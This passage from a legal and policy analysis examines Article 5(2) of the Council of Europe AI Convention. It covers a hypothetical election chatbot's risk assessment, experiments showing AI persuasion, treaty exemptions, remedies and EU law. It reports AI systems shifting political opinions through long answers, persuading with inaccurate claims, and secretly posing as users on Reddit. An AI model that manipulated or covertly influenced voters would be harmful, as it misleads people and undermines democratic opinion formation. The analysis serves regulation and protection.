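They consult parties of different sizes, the electoral commission and groups of voters. Users can report that an answer was confusing or offensive, but they are poor judges of its accuracy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between the share of inaccurate claims someone had heard and their sense that the other side had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The company therefore could not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the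 chatbot was accurate, let alone balanced.

### What experiments on persuasion add

To estimate scale and probability, the assessors need to know how much a conversation with AI can change a political opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with people who chatted about a non-political topic, those who talked to the AI moved about 13 points towards the position it argued for. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared and could win cash bonuses, moved people by about 8 points.

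Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants from the three experiments on attitudes rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In an election a few weeks after the conversation, the effect would probably be between the immediate and later figures.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. This matters for the company's chatbot because a question-answering service naturally produces long replies full of facts.

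Profiling may matter less than prompt C.1.2 suggests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported three experiments with almost 77,000 participants. Personalising messages increased their persuasiveness less than training a model to persuade or instructing it how to. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An assessor who concentrated on the chatbot's memory could overlook the content of its ordinary answers.

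Neither of these studies measured votes. Lin and colleagues came closer in 2025, with experiments on the American, Canadian and Polish elections in which AI models argued for one of the two leading candidates. Voters who had leaned towards the other candidate moved by up to about four points in the United States and about ten in Canada and Poland, but these experiments also measured only the preferences and intentions that voters stated.

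All of these experiments used AI that was meant to persuade, unlike the company's chatbot. The participants were also paid to hold a sustained conversation. In a real campaign, many people would ask one question and leave, and they would also hear from friends, journalists and rival parties. Experiments can measure how a conversation affects the person who has it, but not how many people will have such conversations, whether the chatbot will lean consistently in one direction, or how much of its influence other messages will cancel out.

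Small effects could still matter. If 1% of the two million users switched from one leading party to the other, 20,000 votes would move and the gap between the parties would change by 40,000 votes, or one percentage point of the four million cast. The 1% is an assumption, and no experiment has yet measured the true figure for a chatbot that only answers questions.

### How two careful assessors could disagree

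The guidance does not say how to combine the four variables. Assessors may use numbers, a risk matrix, qualitative judgement or fixed rules. By contrast, Leslie and colleagues proposed a formula for the first stage:

risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity runs from 1 (moderate or minor harm) to 4 (catastrophic). The number of people affected scores 0.5 for up to 10,000 and rises in half-point steps to 2 for more than a million. Likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). A total of up to 5 across the three scores is low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

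Two assessors could apply this formula to the chatbot's possible slant as follows:

| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 2: the damage to democratic debate is temporary | 3: the damage is significant and enduring |
| People affected | 2: more than a million | 2: more than a million |
| Likelihood | 2: possible | 3: likely |
| Total | 6: moderate risk | 8: very high risk |

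The first assessor emphasizes that the effects fade and that nobody has told the chatbot to persuade. The second points out that an election result lasts for years even if the opinions behind it don't, and that the chatbot's long, factual answers resemble those that were most persuasive in the experiments. Both have read the same evidence carefully, but their scores differ by one point on each of two scales, which is enough to put one overall rating below "high" and the other above it.

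For a score of 8, Leslie and colleagues would have had the company examine whether the risk could be made tolerable at all, and would have recommended that it involve the affected people extensively. They intended the scores only as a preliminary guide and warned that human rights risks cannot be reduced to a quantified cost-benefit analysis. They describe a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as high risk, but their formula gives it a score of 5.5, which is moderate.

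The formula also does not measure harm to democracy very well. The number of people affected can add at most 2 points, half as much as gravity or likelihood, and a chatbot with 50 million users scores the same as one with two million. Reversibility is considered only at a later stage. The adopted guidance corrects both problems in principle, since it emphasises wide scope and lasting effects for democracy and includes reversibility from the start. But it sets no weights, so assessors who agree on all four variables can still disagree about the result. One might add up scores and find a moderate risk, while another might require the fullest assessment for any possible lasting effect on a national election.

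One possible middle course is the European Commission's method for EU-funded AI researchers. It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, according to Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. In the chatbot's case, good data protection could therefore not offset a serious risk to opinion formation. The two assessors would still have to decide whether the harm was temporary or lasting.

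### What the company could do about it

The first assessor might accept a plan to cite sources, test the chatbot with matching questions about each party and monitor its answers. The second might want the chatbot's memory switched off for political questions and an independent test before launch. The company could also shorten the chatbot's answers. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and messages of about 50 words, its effect fell by about four points and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. But participants also felt they had learned less, so shortening answers to limit their influence would also reduce their benefit to voters.

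Timing matters more for this harm than for many others. Before polling day, the company can send a correction to everyone who received a slanted answer, although some will already have made up their minds. Afterwards, people who change their opinions cannot change their votes, and there is no obvious way to compensate someone for an opinion she might otherwise have formed. Restoring and compensating, the last two options in HUDERIA's order of preference, therefore offer little, and most of the protection has to come from the company's actions before and during the campaign.

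### Use of the method so far

The Council of Europe has started to train people in HUDERIA through its *HUDERIA Academy*, a two-day exercise in which participants apply the method to a model case. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* records about 90 participants at the launch in Strasbourg. The model case has to be generic enough not to suggest a particular country. That is sensible for training, but the effect of an election chatbot depends heavily on the country's parties, media and voting system.

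At a closed meeting in February 2026, practitioners discussed how usable COBRA was. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities* announced a test from 17 to 19 November on a local government case. The Council of Europe's accounts of the academy and the February meeting contain no findings on whether different teams reach similar results or whether the method catches harms they would otherwise miss. The CDNET has until the end of June 2027 to set up an online platform where users can share their experience of applying the method.

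## Legal criticisms of the provision and the replies to them

Most legal criticism is about the Convention as a whole, but two objections are specific to Article 5(2). Critics argue that its duty is too vague to enforce and that it could encourage governments to police speech. The remaining criticisms are about private companies, national security and enforcement, where other articles limit what Article 5(2) can do.

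### A vague and weak duty

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, had representatives in the EU's negotiating delegation. In March 2024, as the talks were ending, it warned that the draft was so general and declaratory that states would apply it in different ways, undermining legal certainty and the treaty's added value. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), who represented non-governmental organisations in the CAI, told Reuters in September that the obligations were so broad and had so many caveats that it was doubtful whether anyone could enforce them effectively.

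In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, compares the treaty with the 2020 feasibility study behind it. The study found several gaps in the law. One was that existing human rights are worded too generally to show what they require of AI. Another was that human rights law tends to miss harm to society as a whole, such as interference with elections, because it focuses on identifiable victims. Stoyanova treats Article 5 as the response to harm of this kind, but argues that the treaty does little about the general wording, because Article 4 only refers states back to their existing obligations. Article 5(2) has the same weakness, since it also relies on existing law for the meaning of "freely".

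However, part of Stoyanova's analysis makes the gap between "seek to" and "to ensure" look narrower. She disputes the drafters' description of the duties behind Article 4 as obligations of result, because harm alone never puts a state in breach of its duty to prevent harm. Courts also consider whether the state knew or should have known about the risk, whether it could have reduced the risk, and whether it could reasonably have been expected to act. If she is right, even a duty "to ensure" depends partly on reasonable effort. The main difference is then that courts have decades of practice in judging reasonable effort to protect life or privacy, and very little in judging efforts to protect opinion formation.

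Supporters of a framework treaty can reply that the vagueness was deliberate. The feasibility study gave three reasons for this format: detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to join a framework, and rigid regulation could hold back innovation. The Convention's preamble says that further instruments may supplement it (Council of Europe, 2024). The CAI's mandate, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, also allowed for additional binding or non-binding instruments on particular sectors. A supplementary treaty could start with the states that wanted it, whereas an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it.

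Bergamini (2026) reported to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* that an expert committee is examining whether a legal instrument on foreign information manipulation and interference is feasible. Such an instrument could supplement Article 5(2) by saying more precisely what states must do about foreign campaigns, but it would not cover domestic parties or companies that only want their users' attention. The argument that vague wording attracts more states also remains unproven, as the convention has received only two ratifications in more than two years.

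### Private companies

Companies run most of the chatbots and news feeds that could shape political opinions, but the Convention treats companies differently from public authorities. Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires a Party to "address risks and impacts" in line with the Convention's object and purpose. It can do so by applying Chapters II to VI, which include Article 5, or by taking "other appropriate measures".

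The first drafts covered AI activities by public and private actors alike, but the finished draft treated the two unequally. Fanucci called the difference a double standard. In early 2024, AlgorithmWatch, ECNL and other civil society groups urged the negotiators to cover both sectors equally. The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, welcomed the finished draft in its opinion of 16 April 2024, but according to Digital Watch it also noted the unequal coverage. It called on member states to recognise, when they ratified, that the principles and obligations applied fully to private actors.

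Each Party has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch government's Treaty Database records three declarations, all made before Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified in October 2026 and had to choose:

- Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- The EU will do the same, through its AI Act, and says that other EU laws may contribute.
- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them.

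Norway and Ukraine have only signed, so their declarations show what they intend to do once they are bound. Parties can change their declarations at any time.

The drafters reply that the second option still imposes a duty. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party must have measures that address a risk and cannot merely acknowledge it. But these measures can be voluntary, so a government might rely on AI companies' own pledges about elections. The drafters expected Parties that chose this option to develop their approach over time. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because both leave states wide discretion.

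The choice may matter more for Article 5(2) than for some other provisions. A Party that chose "other appropriate measures" could argue that Article 5(2) binds it only for public-sector AI. It would still have a general duty to address the risks companies pose to democracy, but the wording about public debate and opinions would not apply to companies. This may explain the commentary's odd reference to "public sector uses". A Party can avoid the problem by making the same choice as Norway.

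Later work by the Council of Europe strengthens the case for doing so. *Generative AI and democracy* (2026), its study of AI in public debate, found that making the technology safe is not enough. The effects also depend on the setting in which people use it, including whether regulators promote public innovation when society's interests outweigh those of a few technology companies. The draft resolution in Bergamini's report went further, describing how platforms profile and target people "ultimately with the aim of manipulating their opinions". It also warned that someone could program chatbots to censor content or give biased answers.

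On 24 June, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) adopted a resolution with the same title as the report. It urged member and observer states to ratify the Convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026). Assembly resolutions are not binding, so governments can still choose either option.

### National security and research

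The civil society groups also asked the negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The adopted text excludes national defence entirely, as the Council of Europe's Statute does, but exempts national security only conditionally. Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the Convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect "its democratic institutions and processes".

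According to the Explanatory Report, the national security exemption applies to an activity only to the extent that it really concerns national security, so a security system that also has other uses stays within the Convention for those uses. The Convention also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Existing courts can still review security services. In *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), for instance, the European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden's safeguards for bulk interception of communications were inadequate.

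These conditions leave two problems for opinion formation. First, a security service that used AI to influence its own citizens' political views would breach the condition on democratic processes, but secrecy would make the breach hard to discover. The Party also need not apply the Convention's rules on documentation and independent oversight to such work. Second, the condition covers only the Party's own democratic institutions and processes, because the text says "its". If the service ran fake accounts in a neighbour's election, the neighbour would have to rely on other international law, such as the rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

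The Bergamini draft asked states to reflect on whether regulation is needed for AI developed specifically for national security and defence. The EU is unlikely to press the issue among the Parties. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) on ratification, the European Commission said it should not discuss or take a position on national security activities in the Conference of the Parties.

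The research exemption in Article 3(3) is narrower. It covers systems not yet available for use, unless researchers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company would normally be exempt if it tested a persuasive model on informed volunteers, but not if it secretly tested the model on voters during a campaign. The risk of secret testing is real, since researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of a Reddit forum in 2024 and 2025 without telling them. The drafters expected that once a system was available for use, it would comply in principle with the Convention, including in how it had been designed.

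### Remedies and oversight

Article 9 requires accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Article 14 requires remedies only for "violations of human rights", and only where a Party's international obligations already require them. A voter whom a chatbot has covertly steered therefore has to show that this violated a right, such as privacy or the freedom to hold opinions. If the chatbot has slightly influenced a million voters, there may be no individual with a strong claim, although Article 5 was meant to address this kind of wider harm.

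Stoyanova also criticises the thresholds. Parties must ensure that systems are documented if they could "significantly" affect human rights, and each Party judges what is significant. She argues that human rights law requires remedies for minor interferences too, even if the procedures can be simpler. She also criticises Article 15(2), which requires Parties only to "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know they are dealing with AI. Someone who doesn't know an AI system was involved is unlikely to complain about it.

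Complaints by organisations could help when harm affects many people, but each only slightly. The Explanatory Report says that effective redress may include complaints by public interest organisations, if national law allows them. A consumer group or election watchdog could then combine evidence from many users, which no single voter could collect.

At the international level, the recommendations of the Conference of the Parties are not binding, though the drafters expected Parties to take them into account in good faith. Each Party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties that disagree must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, and neither can take the dispute to a court under the Convention without the other's consent. The Convention gives individuals no complaints procedure. A framework treaty can have stronger monitoring. Under the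 Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, an advisory committee of independent experts examines each state's reports. The AI Convention creates no such committee, although the Conference may propose ways to involve experts.

National oversight bodies are more promising. Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one, which must be independent and have enough powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance with "the obligations in this Convention". These include Article 5(2), so an oversight body could investigate harm to democracy without an individual victim, which a court applying Article 14 could not do. If national law gave it the powers, the body might compare a chatbot's answers about different political parties, demand the chatbot's risk assessment or publish its own findings before election day.

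The negotiators also weakened the provisions on oversight. Stoyanova notes that the first draft called for national supervisory authorities, whose procedures could have led to a system being banned. She is also concerned that the Explanatory Report describes the independence of oversight bodies as distance from the government and legislature, but does not mention companies.

The European Court of Human Rights has no power to enforce the AI Convention, but it often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the Court held that it could do this even when the state concerned had not ratified the other treaty. Stoyanova expects the AI Convention's principles to help courts develop human rights standards in this way. She suggests, for instance, that dignity and autonomy could in some contexts support a right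 not to deal with an AI system. When she wrote in 2025, the Court had not yet decided a case about harm from AI, and its closest rulings concerned surveillance and facial recognition.

The European Court of Human Rights has considered interference in elections under Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention, which requires elections that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people". In *Bradshaw and Others v. United Kingdom* (2025), three politicians complained that the British government had not responded properly to Russian interference. The Court found no violation, but said that states should not remain passive when there is evidence of a threat to their democratic processes, and left them a wide choice of means. This duty is close to the one in Article 5(2), and it already binds nearly all of the Council of Europe's member states. A future applicant could cite Article 5(2)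 to argue that the duty under Protocol No. 1 includes protecting how voters form opinions, but would still have to show that the state's response was unreasonable.

### Government action against disinformation

A government that protects opinions by restricting false or manipulative speech can end up deciding which opinions people hear. Irene Khan, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned in a 2021 report that states had often responded to disinformation in heavy-handed ways that harmed human rights. Her warning predates the Convention but applies to Article 5(2), because the drafters gave measures against disinformation as an example of how to implement it.

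Under Article 21, the main safeguard, nothing in the Convention limits the human rights guaranteed by a Party's own laws or its other treaties. Paragraph 48 of the Explanatory Report states that Article 5 does not change existing standards on expression, and Article 21 puts that point in the treaty itself. If the United States ratified the Convention, its constitutional protection of speech would still apply in full.

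Article 22 allows a Party to grant "a wider measure of protection" than the Convention requires, but it does not override the human rights that Article 21 preserves, including those of speakers. A government might claim that a broad ban on political falsehoods gives voters wider protection, but Article 22 means only that the Convention itself does not prevent such a ban.

To counter deepfakes, the Bergamini draft suggested that states could introduce "mandatory content fact-checking, debunking and watermarking" on social media. Watermarking shows where material came from and leaves the audience to judge it, but mandatory fact-checking requires someone to decide what is true, often during a campaign when the facts are in dispute. Whether such fact-checking was compatible with freedom of expression would depend on who did it, what happened to the disputed posts and whether the people who posted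 them could appeal.

European case law already limits the harshest measures. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a lawyer whom Ukrainian courts had convicted for passing on a forged newspaper report that a presidential candidate had died. It held that freedom of expression covers discussing or spreading information even when people strongly suspect that it may be false. Parties can implement Article 5(2) more safely through measures that give officials no control over individual messages, such as opening ranking systems to outside researchers, supporting independent media and teaching digital skills, which Article 20 already requires them to promote.

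Articles 21 and 22 therefore answer the legal objection, but they cannot prevent abuse where courts are weak or slow. A government could cite Article 5(2) to justify a restrictive law, win an election under that law, and lose a court challenge to it years later.

### What the paragraph adds for the European Union

The EU is the larger of the two entities that have ratified the Convention, and the European Parliament consented to ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the European Commission proposed to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. It argued that the EU could join without its member states because EU law already largely covers the Convention's subject. The Commission therefore did not expect Article 5(2) to require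 much that was new.

Two parts of the AI Act come closest to Article 5(2). The first bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The second classifies systems intended to influence elections, referendums or people's votes as high-risk. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for systems meant to influence votes now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

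| | Article 5(2) of the Convention | AI Act ban on manipulation | AI Act high-risk category for voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The EU, as a Party | Companies and public bodies that supply or use the system | Companies and public bodies that supply or use the system |
| What it covers | Democratic processes, including the free formation of opinions | Manipulation that distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | Systems intended to influence votes |
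| What it requires | Measures that seek to protect | No supply or use of such systems | Risk management, documentation and human oversight, among other duties |
| When it applies | Once the Convention is in force | Since 2 February 2025 | From 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act is much more precise, and a company that breaks its ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban is also narrower. It applies only when a system appreciably impairs someone's "ability to make an informed decision" and so changes their decision. The CAI abandoned similar wording in favour of "opinions". The ban would be hard to apply to a system that slowly changed people's views about a minority when no particular vote or purchase was at stake. It is also unclear when a changed vote counts as significant harm.

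The high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, so it covers a campaign's persuasion bot but probably not a general chatbot that answers political questions with an unintended slant. Stoyanova points out that a system on the Act's high-risk list can also be exempt from the classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. She uses this to argue that the Convention's lack of risk categories need not make it weaker. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a bot that tailored its arguments to each voter's profile would remain high-risk.

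Other EU rules fill part of the gap. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. The EU's law on political advertising requires transparency for ads distributed with AI. A voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models lists harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess.

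Article 5(2) could still affect EU law. Treaties the EU has concluded bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation, so EU courts try to read that legislation consistently with them. Article 5(2) is probably too vague to be grounds for striking down an EU law, but it could support a broader reading of an ambiguous one. It would also make existing protections harder to repeal without replacing them. The 2026 postponement shows how easily the dates can move, but a 16-month delay would be unlikely to breach such a flexible duty.

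The Convention also requires independent oversight, but under the Commission's proposal, the Commission itself will monitor implementation at EU level. The Commission is the EU's executive, so it may not be as independent of government as the drafters wanted. The EU could address this by relying on existing independent bodies, such as the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU institutions' use of AI under the AI Act.

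The EU's largest influence may be on other Parties. The European Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the Convention began with the EU and four other Parties with one vote each, the EU would cast 27 of the 31 votes. When the Conference decided by vote, the EU could then largely determine its recommendations on what "freely" means, including for countries that have no equivalent of the AI Act. The Parties must agree on the voting rules by consensus within a year of the Convention's entry into force, so any of them could block the EU's plan.
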